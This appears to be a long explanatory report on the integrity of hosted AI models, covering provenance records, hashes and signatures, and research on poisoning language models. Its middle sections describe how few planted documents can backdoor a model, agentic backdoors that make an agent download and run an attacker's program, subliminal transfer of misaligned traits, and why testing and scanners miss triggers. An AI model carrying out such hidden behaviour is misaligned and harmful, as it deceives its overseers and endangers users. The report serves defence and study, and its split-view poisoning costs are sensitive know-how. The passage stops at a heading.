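# Running services on hosted AI models: data provenance, model integrity and the decision to keep a model serving

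## What a hosted model service consists of, and where its integrity can fail

A hosted model is a trained artificial intelligence (AI) model that runs on a company's machines and answers requests over a network. Chat assistants and image generators usually work this way, and so do much smaller models, such as one that scores card payments for signs of fraud. The provider is the organisation responsible for the service built on the model. It either runs the model itself or pays another company to do so. A consumer is any person, business or program that uses the model's outputs.

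Consumers see little besides the model's outputs. They rely on the provider to know what data the model was trained on and to notice if the model in service differs from the one the provider tested. A model has integrity if its makers produced it as they claim and nobody has since altered it without authorization.

### How the service works

Every model has an architecture, which sets the order and layout of its mathematical operations, and weights, the numbers those operations use. Training sets the weights. A training program runs examples through the model, measures how far each output is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the gap. It repeats this many times. Fine-tuning means training a trained model further, usually on a much smaller dataset, to suit it to a particular task. Inference means running the trained model on an input to get an output.

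The largest current models have between hundreds of billions and a few trillion parameters, most of them weights, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a whitepaper by the AI security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic. Nobody can tell which documents shaped a model by reading its parameters, so providers rely mostly on records to learn about its origins.

The US patent *Managing artificial intelligence models to identify goals of malicious attackers* (2025) gives a small but complete example of a hosted model service, which detects whether people in images are wearing masks. Social media platforms supply the training images, some labelled and some not. A training system trains a model on them and stores it in a database of model versions. A security camera then sends new images to the service, which selects a stored version, runs it and sends the result to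 a shop's loss-prevention system, which may raise an alert. The camera images can also be added to the stored training data, so an image sent for detection may later help train a new version of the model.

Before each update, the provider in this example takes a snapshot, a stored copy of the model's state from which it can restore the model. A full snapshot holds everything needed to rebuild the model. An incremental snapshot holds only part of that, such as the weights that have changed since the last full snapshot, so it takes less space but can't be used without that full copy. The patent's snapshots can also include the sources of the training data and the version's outputs. Storing all this costs almost nothing for a small classifier. A full copy of a model with a trillion weights takes up about two terabytes at the common two bytes per weight, so its provider will consider more carefully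 how many to keep.

Large language models follow the same route from data to consumer, but serving them involves more components. The serving system loads the weights onto specialised chips and applies a configuration that consists of standing instructions placed before the user's text, settings for how random the answers are, and filters on inputs and outputs. Many providers also quantize the model, storing its weights at lower numerical precision so that it costs less to run. A change to any of these can alter the answers without changing the original weights file.

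Hashes and digital signatures, two tools for detecting changes to files, recur at every stage. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if any bit of the file changes. A digital signature ties a file to the holder of a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the secret key signed the file and that the file has not changed since. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency wrote with American, Australian, New Zealand and British partner agencies, recommends hashing datasets to detect changes in storage or transit, signing the original version, and having whoever revises the data sign the revision.

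### The wording of the patents

Patents describe this arrangement as a company providing "computer-implemented services" with "inference models", and they use "inference" for both the output and the act of producing it. Much of this wording comes from a family of patents and applications that the computer maker Dell has filed since 2022. An early one, filed on 30 November 2022, appears in Prosecution Insights' *System and Method for Managing Deployment of Related Inference Models* (2026), on a website that reproduces patent examiners' decisions. Prosecution Insights also reproduces a claim, on returning a compromised model to an earlier state, that ends with "using the updated inference model to provide computer implemented services".

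The mask-recognition patent, whose text closely matches Dell's, has four parts:

- **Data sources** supply both the training data and the inputs on which the model will run.
- **The model manager** trains the model, runs it, updates it, takes the snapshots and repairs the model if its training data turns out to be bad.
- **The snapshot store** keeps the earlier states.
- **Inference consumers** receive the outputs and build their own services on them.

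The manager divides a fixed amount of computing power between training and serving, so consumers may go without outputs during retraining. This constraint is much of the reason the patents emphasize snapshots.

The vocabulary is useful for reading the patents, but it is not evidence that the methods work. A patent sets out what its owner claims to have invented, and the owner need not show how well the method performs in practice. An examiner has also rejected one application, which Dell filed on 29 December 2022, for a method of keeping poisoned data out of models by scoring new data against old. In the final rejection, in Prosecution Insights' *System and Method for Preventing Introduction of Poisoned Training Data* (2026), the examiner treats that comparison as an abstract idea that a person could carry out mentally, and finds the main claims obvious in light of earlier work. After a final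 rejection in the United States, an applicant can still seek to amend the claims or appeal.

### Failures along the chain

A model's integrity can fail because of its training data. The NSA and its partners warn that third-party data may contain inaccurate material, by accident or by design, and that the damage can spread to any later model built on the compromised one. Data poisoning is the deliberate form, in which someone plants or alters training data to change what a model learns.

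A careful provider can miss poisoned data because web pages change. The curators of many image datasets publish a list of web addresses, and each user downloads the images later. IEEE Spectrum reported on two possible attacks that the computer scientist Florian Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated on ten popular datasets. One exploits the difference between the images the curators saw and those a user later downloads. Data that comes back from the running service, such as the camera images in the mask example, can also be poisoned. The agencies therefore call for fresh verification each time new data or user feedback goes into a model.

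A model trained on clean data can still be compromised if someone interferes with the training. An intruder could change the training program, the labels or the settings, and an employee could do so by mistake. In *Becoming the trainer*, Hawkins, who simulates attacks for IBM, calls training the most critical phase in the lifecycle of a machine-learning system. Companies that hand training to a contractor, or start from a model that somebody else trained, take on this risk without being able to watch for it. *Building Trust in AI*, by the Intel researchers Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, lists compromised training procedures and backdoors among the dangers for such companies. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

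A dataset can also endanger the machines that process it. Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for public download, described an intrusion that began with a malicious dataset in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company found no evidence that the intruder had tampered with public models or datasets.

Once training ends, the weights are a file that people copy, convert and move. Anyone with write access to the storage can change the weights without access to the data or the training program. A hash taken at the end of training will expose the change unless the attacker can also replace the reference hash. Legitimate conversions such as quantization also change the hash, so after each one the provider needs a new hash and a record linking it to the old one. Attackers can also target the software around the weights. *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*,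 from C2PA, the standards body behind a widely used format for signed origin records on photos and video, has separate chapters on data, software and model poisoning.

An intact file in storage does not establish which model is answering requests. Even without an attacker, the serving system may load last month's version because someone forgot to update a setting, send requests to a smaller model at busy hours, or run the right weights under altered standing instructions. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe hardware that produces a signed statement of which program is running, which helps protect against tampering with the serving program. In their reference design, however, that program is a general-purpose loader that can serve many models, so verifying it does not by itself identify the weights. For models that states might try to steal or manipulate, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data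 Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built facilities with strict partitioning and one-way data links. Few commercial services will be able to justify that expense.

The last failure happens outside the provider's systems, after a consumer has acted on an output that later proves wrong. *Managing impact of poisoned inferences on deployments of hardware to downstream consumers* (Ezrielev, Kushnir and Savir, 2026), a Dell patent, describes a business that used a poisoned model's recommendations to choose the computer hardware it shipped to customers. Replacing the model does not fix the hardware already installed. The patent's method is to estimate how far that hardware falls short of what an unpoisoned model would have recommended, and to add components where the shortfall is large enough and the estimate certain enough. To do this, the provider must first know which version of the model produced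 each output and who received it.

### Authentic, fit, and actually used

People often ask whether a model's data is "trustworthy" or "has integrity" as if that were a single question. The US intelligence community's definition of data integrity, which the NSA quotes, is a case in point. It covers the degree to which users can trust data because of its provenance, pedigree, lineage and conformance with business rules, and then adds a narrower sense for data in transit, that nobody has changed it unexpectedly. A provider needs to pull three questions apart:

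1. **Is the data authentic?** It came from the stated source, and nobody has altered it since.
2. **Is the data fit?** It is accurate, harmless and lawful to use for this purpose.
3. **Does the served model derive from it?** The model now answering requests really learned from this data, directly or through an earlier model.

Suppose the mask-recognition company buys 50,000 labelled photographs from an agency. The agency's signature checks out, so the data is authentic. But the agency's staff labelled everyone in a scarf as masked and copied some of the photographs without permission, so the data is unfit. The company corrects the labels, obtains the missing licences and trains a new model, but through an oversight the serving system keeps loading the old one. The dataset is now fit and well documented, but customers are still getting answers from a model that wasn't trained on it. Unlike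 the agency's signed but mislabelled data, an unsigned copy of good photographs from an unofficial website may be accurate, though the company cannot show where it came from.

Each question needs its own evidence. Data provenance, the record of where data came from, who handled it and under what terms, is mainly evidence of authenticity. It can support a judgement about lawfulness, since it includes the terms, but it cannot establish accuracy. The agencies' guidance quotes the same caution about signed metadata on media files, which gives context about origin and edits but doesn't show whether the content is "true". Judging fitness requires examining the data itself. A small team can look through 50,000 photographs, but nobody can read all the web-scale text behind a large language model, so any answer about that text's fitness rests on sampling and automated filters. Answering the third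 question requires data lineage, the record of how data was transformed and which datasets, models and outputs derive from it, and a check on the system that is actually running.

### What different providers can see

How many of these questions a provider can answer depends on how it got its model. Some providers train their own, and some fine-tune a model that another developer trained. Others only send requests to someone else's model through an application programming interface (API), a defined way for one program to call another.

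| | Trains its own model | Fine-tunes another developer's model | Only calls an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original training data | Yes | Rarely in full | No |
| Fine-tuning data | Yes | Its own | No |
| Weights file | Yes | Only if it holds the file itself | No |
| Serving configuration | Yes, on machines it controls | Yes, on machines it controls | Only the settings that the API exposes |

Even a company that trains its own model may have bought or scraped much of the data, and it may rent the machines. Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish between renting bare infrastructure, on which the model's owner builds its own serving system, and renting inference as a finished service, such as Amazon Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI. With a finished service, the cloud company runs much of the serving system, so the model's owner has to take more of the configuration on trust.

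The same whitepaper notes that a company which adapts a base model with its own data may count as the model's owner. Such an owner still cannot see how the base model was trained. The NSA and its partners want the developers of foundation models (large general-purpose models on which others build) to give assurances about their data and sources, and to certify that the training data contained no known compromised material. Such a certificate covers only the problems that the developer has found. A company that fine-tunes a model through the developer's own hosted service can inspect even less, because the tuned weights usually stay on the developer's machines.

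A provider that only calls an API has the developer's documentation, a contract, a model name and the outputs. It cannot compute a hash of the weights, and the developer has good reason to prevent this. Keeping the weights secret from users and cloud companies is one of the main purposes of the protected systems that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe. The model name in a request is a label that the API's operator controls. The provider can still vet the material it adds to each request, log every output with the date and model name, and test the answers for changes.

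## How bad training data changes a model, and why testing can miss it

Providers usually find out what bad data has done to a model by testing the model. How well this works depends mostly on how often the tests include the affected inputs.

### Errors, stale data and poisoning

Ordinary errors are unplanned mistakes, such as when the agency staff in the earlier example labelled every scarf as a mask. The model learns the mistake and repeats it whenever a scarf appears. Shoppers wear scarves all winter, so testing on a few hundred camera images should expose the problem if those images are labelled correctly. Stale data was correct when it was collected. A fraud model trained on last year's card payments will miss some of this year's schemes, and a test set from last year won't reveal the decline because it is stale too.

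Data poisoning is deliberate, and its crudest form makes a model worse at everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained matched language models, some on clean text and some on text with a known share of corrupted material. They then compared the models' perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, on clean passages. The relative increase in perplexity, Δ, roughly followed a power law:

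Δ ≈ C × ε^a

Here ε is the corrupted share of the training text, and C and a are constants fitted to the results. Doubling the corrupted share doubles the damage if a is 1 and quadruples it if a is 2. The fitted values of a were not whole numbers and varied with model size and length of training. In all cases the damage grew with the corrupted share, so an attacker who wants to ruin a large model this way needs a great deal of bad text, and an ordinary quality test will detect the damage.

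Poisoning can also change a model's behaviour in particular cases without affecting its general quality. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text mixed with a little planted text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. When planted text made up 0.1% of the training tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), the largest model preferred the promoted company in 71.5% of tests using otherwise identical sentences, compared with 52.5% for a clean model of the same size. A provider could catch this by asking the model about Boeing and Airbus, but only if someone thought to test that pair.

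A backdoor affects only inputs that contain its trigger, which may be a nonsense string that no honest user would type or something as ordinary as a company's name in a file path.

### The 250-document study

Earlier research on poisoning generally assumed that an attacker controlled some percentage of the training data. Larger models would then be safer, because they train on more text and the attacker would need to plant proportionally more. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI) and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute.

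The researchers trained models from scratch at four sizes, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. The usual amount of training text was about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb for using computing power efficiently. At that ratio, the largest model trained on about 260 billion tokens, more than 20 times as many as the smallest. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, which made 24 combinations. They ran each combination three times with different random seeds, producing 72 models.

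The planted behaviour was harmless gibberish, which the model was to produce after a trigger phrase. The researchers chose it because they could measure it during pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text, without fine-tuning the model. They gave each model 300 ordinary text excerpts, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of what it wrote. If perplexity was more than 50 higher with the trigger, the text was noticeably degraded.

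The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents and succeeded at every size with 250, when perplexity had risen by more than 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's. The outcome depended on the number of poisoned documents, with almost no effect from their share of the data. Doubling the clean text for the smaller models didn't weaken the attack either.

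Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in smaller experiments with other behaviours. They continued training Pythia, an openly published model with 6.9 billion parameters, so that a trigger made it switch from English to German. Across poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%, the attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. They also fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's API gave similar results, so the finding also applies to companies that tune a model they can't inspect. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) likewise reports a threshold of about 50 poisoned examples when models of 1 billion to 8 billion parameters are fine-tuned on 1,000 to 10,000 examples.

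The pretraining result has limits. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest commercial models. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more harmful behaviour, such as bypassing safety guardrails, which earlier researchers found harder to plant. The researchers also didn't put the models through realistic post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. In the Pythia runs, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor.

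### Harmful backdoors and later training

Hu, Hu and colleagues address two of those gaps in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026). They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% was poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that operates a computer by typing commands. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program chosen by the attacker.

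The backdoor survived the clean post-training. When the trigger was a company's name in a file path, the largest agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 51.9% for the middle-sized agent and 13.1% for the smallest. When the trigger was a rare string of characters, the largest agent's figure was only 10.5%.

These results came from about 500,000 poisoned documents. When Hu and colleagues cut the number to 2,500 and used the rare string, the largest agent issued the command on only 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. Souly and colleagues got a much stronger effect with 250 documents, a tenth as many. The two experiments differ in too many ways for this to refute the constant-number finding, but it is a reason not to claim that 250 documents are enough to put a dangerous backdoor in a finished product.

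The evidence on model size is mixed. Hu and colleagues found that larger models retained the backdoor better, and they expect production models to be at least as vulnerable, though they couldn't afford to test this. Graf and colleagues found the reverse for their planted brand preferences. After instruction tuning on clean data, their smallest model kept about 40% of the shift, while the two largest kept less than 15%. A preference between two companies may be easier to train away than a command tied to a specific trigger, but neither experiment tested this explanation.

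### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Unlike the poisoned documents in these studies, the training data in subliminal learning contains no offending text for a reviewer to find. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported the effect in 2025 and published it in *Nature* in April 2026. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats, then have it continue sequences of numbers. They fine-tune a "student" model on the numbers alone. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes says cats, although its training data never mentions them. The effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and researchers have also found it in smaller open models from the Qwen and Gemma families.

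More worrying traits can pass the same way. *人工知能* ("Artificial intelligence"), a Japanese-language press summary from Nature Asia, describes students trained on number sequences from a misaligned teacher, one that behaved in ways its developers would not want. The students gave harmful answers even though the researchers had filtered out numbers with negative associations.

The transfer occurred mainly when teacher and student were the same model, for example when both were GPT-4.1. The effect seems to depend on how the data interacts with the weights that teacher and student share. If the numbers instead contained a coded message about cats, a student built on a different model should be able to learn it too, and mostly it doesn't. This helps explain why a human reviewer or a text filter would find only plausible number sequences and miss the problem. The useful warning sign is the data's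 origin, so a provider that trains on machine-written data needs to record which model wrote it and what is known about that model.

The mechanism is still unclear, as Nature Asia notes, and the traits in the experiments were mostly simple, such as favourite animals and trees. The title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to low-rank adaptation, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. If that is right, the risk depends on how a provider fine-tunes. Companies that tune models through OpenAI's API can't easily judge that risk, because OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its procedure.

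Using a different base model is not a complete defence either. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes a related attack that used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini as the teacher and three sizes of Google's Gemma 3 as students. The researchers built 30 datasets, each meant to change the student's attitude to one public figure. Many worked, though the strength of the effect was unpredictable. A larger proportion worked on the largest student than on the smaller two.

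### How much a clean test result rules out

Suppose a provider tests its model on n requests drawn at random from the traffic the model will serve, and the model handles every one correctly. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^n. That probability is 5% when p is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The provider can then be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the bound is about 0.1%.

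This is useful for ordinary errors, because a mistake that affects 1% of requests would show up about 30 times in 3,000 tests. But a service that handles a million requests a day could fail up to 1,000 times daily and still be within the bound.

The same tests are nearly useless for finding a backdoor. If the trigger occurs in one request in ten million, 3,000 random requests have about a 0.03% chance of including it. The provider would need about 30 million tests for a 95% chance of including it at least once. The bound also assumes that future traffic will resemble the test requests, but an attacker who knows the trigger can send it at any time.

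A test may miss the bad behaviour even if it includes the trigger. Hu and colleagues report a rate of 10.5% for the rare string, but this counts every prompt on which the agent misbehaved at least once in 32 attempts. On a single attempt the rate was 1.8%, so a tester who happened to include the trigger and ran the test once would see normal behaviour about 98% of the time.

Standard benchmarks don't help much in detecting poisoned models. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the clean one. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models and found that average accuracy on four benchmarks stayed within about 2.5% of matched clean models. One of the four, TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, moved by up to 10%. But to notice that change, a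 provider needs a clean model fine-tuned in the same way for comparison, and a provider that doubts its own training data may have no data it trusts enough to build that model.

### Searching a finished model for backdoors

Researchers have therefore developed ways to look for a backdoor directly. They test these methods on models in which they planted backdoors themselves, so they know what the methods should find.

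Language models tend to memorise training text, and Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack scanner uses this to look for poisoned examples. It has the model generate text without a prompt, which may reproduce pieces of them. The scanner needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises its results.

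Hughes and colleagues assume an auditor who has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but can't access the training data. Their most successful method, a token look-up, inserts each of about 24,000 candidate tokens into about 150 prompts and ranks the tokens by how often that behaviour follows.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) examines how fine-tuning changed a model's weights. Its method scores the suspect model and flags it if that score is higher than any from a set of clean models.

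A provider with only API access can't compare weights. It could run the token look-up, which needs only the model's answers, but trying 24,000 tokens in 150 prompts each takes 3.6 million requests. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tests another method that needs only answers, which feeds each one back in as the next input and checks for behaviour that looks like a backdoor over many rounds.

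| Method | What it found | False alarms | Backdoors it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger in the Haystack | 36 of 41 backdoored models | None on 13 clean models | Fixed trigger and fixed output, memorised by the model |
| Token look-up | Trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 test cases | No single rate; on one model, 97% of random tokens produced the behaviour | Single-token trigger, with a behaviour the auditor already suspects |
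| Weight comparison | Every backdoored model in the paper | 2 of 6 clean models trained at other learning rates; none after a correction | Backdoors added during fine-tuning |
| Output-to-input loops | Triggers in 2.16% of rounds; none on one of six models | 2 in 1,185 rounds on clean models | Triggers that the model's own answers happen to set off |

The Haystack result is the most impressive, but 13 clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. By the reasoning used above for clean tests, the true rate could be as high as about 21%. Even a much lower rate would be a problem for anyone who scans many models. If one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and the scanner catches 88% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones, only about one alarm in twelve would be correct.

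The scanner also depends on the model producing the trigger unprompted. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports the same kind of sampling on a model whose trigger was a concept, obsessive writing about a fictional franchise. Only one of 512 unprompted samples was related to the backdoor.

The token look-up had an advantage because Hughes and colleagues put the planted trigger on its candidate list. An auditor can try every token in a model's vocabulary, but 24,000 tokens can form 576 million two-token triggers. Methods that adjust an input step by step never found the planted trigger. They instead found general-purpose jailbreaks, which are inputs that get past a model's safeguards whether or not it has a backdoor. Backdoors tied to a concept can also be triggered by related concepts, which may help an auditor. One model trained to respond to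 phrases for Joe Biden also responded to the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama, in up to 97% of tests.

The weight comparison's perfect detection record is not enough to judge the method. False alarms appeared only when the researchers changed the learning rate, which controls how much each training step adjusts the weights, and real suspect models come from many different training recipes. For one model family in the study, the threshold was set using a single clean model. The method also relies on what fine-tuning changed, so a company that starts from another developer's model shouldn't expect it to reveal a backdoor that was already there.

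Detecting a backdoor when it activates may be easier than finding its trigger beforehand. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity while it works on an answer. In deliberately backdoored test models, the probes ranked a response that was about to go wrong above a normal one more than 99% of the time, and some needed no examples of the trigger. The probes need access to the model's internals on every request, which a provider that only calls an API doesn't have.

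## Vetting data before it is used for training

Tests on a finished model can miss a backdoor, so a provider has good reason to look for bad data before training starts. A careful intake process has seven steps, and each has gaps.

| Step | What it can catch | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the source | Unofficial copies, repackaged datasets | Bad data from a genuine source |
| Record terms and consent | Uses that the owner forbids | Wrong licence labels, permission that the owner later withdraws |
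| Compute a hash | Any later change to the data | Anything already wrong with it |
| Verify the signature | Forgeries, unauthorised revisions | Bad data that the real supplier signed |
| Hold in quarantine | Problems that emerge during the wait | Problems that nobody notices in time |
| Screen the contents | Malformed, duplicated or unusual records | Poison that looks ordinary |
| Approve | Skipped steps, incomplete paperwork | Whatever the other steps missed |

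Most of these steps check whether data is authentic or lawful to use, and only screening checks whether it is accurate and harmless. For example, the agency photographs with the mislabelled scarves would pass the source, hash and signature checks.

A provider that hashes the data on arrival, before vetting it, can later show that the dataset it approved is the one it received. Relabelled or cleaned data needs a new hash linked to the old one, as converted weights do.

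### The 2025 guidance from the NSA and its partners

The May 2025 guidance from the NSA and its partner agencies focuses on three risks. The first is the data supply chain, because outside data may be inaccurate or poisoned when it arrives, or someone may tamper with it afterwards. The second is maliciously modified data, which covers deliberate poisoning, though the agencies also discuss missing metadata, statistical bias and duplicates under this heading. The third is data drift, in which a running service's inputs gradually change until they no longer resemble the training data.

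Three of the agencies' ten general practices concern provenance. Besides the hashes and signed revisions already described, the agencies recommend using authoritative sources where possible and logging the path that data takes through the system. They recommend keeping the log in a signed database where entries can be added but not changed. Signatures should follow standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

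The other seven are broader security measures: trusted infrastructure, access controls, encryption, secure storage, privacy techniques, secure deletion and regular risk assessments.

For third-party data, the agencies recommend checking a dataset for malicious or inaccurate material before adding it to the database, then signing it on arrival. If someone crops or resizes an image for lasting use, they should save the result as a new entry and document the change. Before each training run, the provider should verify the database's certificate. If that check fails, the provider should abort the run and audit the whole database.

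Later evidence seems to weaken the agencies' suggestion to add clean data to outnumber a small set of poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues increased the clean fine-tuning data a hundredfold, with little effect on their backdoor. Extra clean data may still help against ordinary errors.

The agencies also say that, as a rule of thumb, gradual changes suggest drift and abrupt ones suggest tampering. But an attacker can add poisoned data slowly, and a backdoor may cause no visible change.

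They acknowledge that filtering web-scale data is still best-effort, with no settled method. They advise any organisation that lacks the resources for the necessary checks to avoid web-crawled datasets until better trust infrastructure exists. Few companies building language models from scratch could follow that advice, but a company training a small classifier often can.

### Recording the source and its terms

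A provenance record is easier to use if every supplier fills in the same fields. The Data & Trust Alliance's *Data Provenance Standards* (2023) proposed eight:

- source
- legal rights
- privacy and protection
- generation date
- data type
- generation method
- intended use and restrictions
- lineage

Each dataset also gets a unique identifier for its record. The alliance is a consortium of large companies. According to IAPP's *Leading corporations proposed data provenance standards*, 19 companies are behind the proposal, including IBM, Pfizer and Nielsen.

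Version 1.0.0 divides the information more finely, into 22 fields. *Frequently Asked Questions*, a page from an independent demonstration project, lists eight about where the data came from, six about how it was created and eight about how others may use it. *OASIS to Advance Global Adoption of Data & Trust Alliance's Data Provenance Standards* (2025) announced a committee to develop that version into formal technical standards. OASIS Open, the international standards organisation that published the announcement, envisages labels for whole databases and for individual tables and columns in its *Call for Participation*. When the committee was announced, the fields were still a consortium's specification, so a provider that wants to require them in a contract should name the version and check whether OASIS has since approved a standard.

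Completed fields can still be wrong, and researchers have measured this for licences. The Data Provenance Initiative is a group of volunteer researchers who trace datasets to their origins. Its first audit, *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023), examined 1,858 text datasets in 44 collections that developers use for fine-tuning. Annotators gathered every licence they could find for each dataset and looked for one that its creators had given to the data itself, not to the accompanying code. If several applied, they classified the dataset by the strictest.

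They then compared their results with the labels on GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code, three sites where developers find datasets. The sites gave no licence for 69% to 72% of the datasets, while the annotators found none for 30%. The labels were too permissive in 29% of cases on GitHub, 27% on Hugging Face and 16% on Papers with Code, usually, it seems, because contributors mistook a code licence for a data licence.

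Those error rates count a missing label as more permissive than a restrictive licence, so the audit's underlying counts are needed to judge how far a provider can rely on a label that permits commercial use. Hugging Face labelled 462 of the datasets as available for commercial use. The annotators confirmed this for 176, found no data licence for 164, and found a restriction to non-commercial or academic use for 122. They also confirmed about two-thirds of GitHub's commercial-use labels and about nine in ten of those on Papers with Code.

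Even if a dataset's licence is correct, the material inside may come with its own terms. *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024) extended the Initiative's audit to 3,916 datasets and traced the terms of their sources. The dataset's licence conflicted with its sources' terms for 79% of text tokens, 55% of speech hours and 65% of video hours. YouTube, for instance, forbids outsiders to crawl its site even if the uploader chose a permissive licence for the video. The paper treats the enforceability of such terms as an open legal question, so these figures measure conflicts between documents, not proven violations.

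Even when a dataset's licence is permissive, the dataset often comes without the documents the licence requires. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) traced 124,278 chains from a dataset through a model to an application. Only 2.3% of the permissively labelled datasets included both the full licence text and a notice naming the rights holder. Many permissive licences require users to pass that notice on, and a provider that never received it can't comply.

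Consent can also change after collection. Many websites have a file called robots.txt that lists the pages that automated crawlers should not visit. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) studied 14,000 web domains behind three widely used training collections. In mid-2023, about 1% of the collections' tokens came from sites that barred at least one of the AI or archiving organisations in the study from crawling any page. By April 2024 the figure was 5% to 7%, and among the largest sources it was 20% to 33%. A site's robots.txt also often conflicted with its terms of service.

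A provider should save dated copies of the licence, the robots.txt file and the terms of service, because they may matter in court. *What Recent Dataset Suits Signal For AI Training Litigation* (Leshchenko, 2026) reports that plaintiffs increasingly ask where a training set came from and what records prove its chain of custody.

The Initiative's records can also be used to filter datasets. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) describes a large collection of public-domain and openly licensed text, whose developers used the Initiative's tools to select task datasets from Hugging Face. They kept a dataset only if it contained English or code, the audit had found an open licence, its original sources were recognised as public domain, and no model had written the text. Rules this strict exclude a lot of useful data, including datasets whose creators never stated a licence.

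### Data written by other models

When a model writes training data, the provider should record that model as a source. Longpre and colleagues found in their 2024 audit that machine-written text had become the fifth-largest source of tokens in the text datasets. Its volume grew from less than 0.1% of that of encyclopedia text in 2020 to about 10% in 2024.

The generating model's terms may restrict what a provider can do with the text. OpenAI's terms, for example, forbid using its models' output to develop competing models. About 99.8% of the text tokens in the audit came from datasets with a non-commercial restriction on at least one source, often because of such terms. Mahari and colleagues note that people dispute whether these terms bind someone who obtained the text from a third party.

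The exact generating model also matters because subliminal learning occurs mainly between copies of the same model. In the 2024 audit, the most common entry for the generating model was "ChatGPT, version unspecified", which covered 15% of the machine-written datasets. That entry is too vague to establish whether the generating model and the model being trained share the same base.

A useful record of machine-written text gives the model's exact version, the date, the prompts, the terms in force at the time and any later filtering. If the model later turns out to be tainted, the provider can find all the text it generated. A web crawl will also pick up unlabelled machine-written text, for which the provider can record only the page and the date.

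### Data that changes between listing and download

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues examined how an outsider with little money could get bad data into large public datasets. They knew of no real attack of this kind at the time and warned the datasets' maintainers about their findings.

The attack on lists of web addresses mentioned earlier, called split-view poisoning, is cheap because domain names expire and anyone can then buy them. The new owner can replace the images but not the captions, which are stored in the list itself.

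The researchers checked ten datasets for expired domains that were for sale. For $1,000, a buyer could have controlled at least 0.02% to 0.79% of the images, depending on the dataset. For $60, a buyer could have controlled about 40,000 images in LAION-400M, or 0.01% of the dataset. Older datasets were more exposed because more of their domains had expired.

Hashes prevent this attack. The curator publishes a hash of each image as it was when listed, and the download program discards any image that doesn't match. This works only if the curator is honest and computes the hashes before an attacker changes any images. Six of the ten datasets adopted the measure after the researchers contacted their maintainers.

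Checking data against exact hashes also rejects files with harmless changes. When the researchers returned to an image dataset from 2018, 2.9 million of its 3.3 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. The check would have discarded 62% of the surviving images, many of which may differ from the originals only in size or compression. Perceptual hashes, which stay the same after small visual changes, would keep more of them, but an attacker can design a poisoned image to match the original's perceptual hash.

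A signature on the published hashes prevents an intruder from replacing them unnoticed, as long as the curator keeps the secret key elsewhere and the provider got the matching public key through a separate channel. The signature doesn't help if someone steals the secret key, and most material on the open web is unsigned.

### Edits timed to a public snapshot

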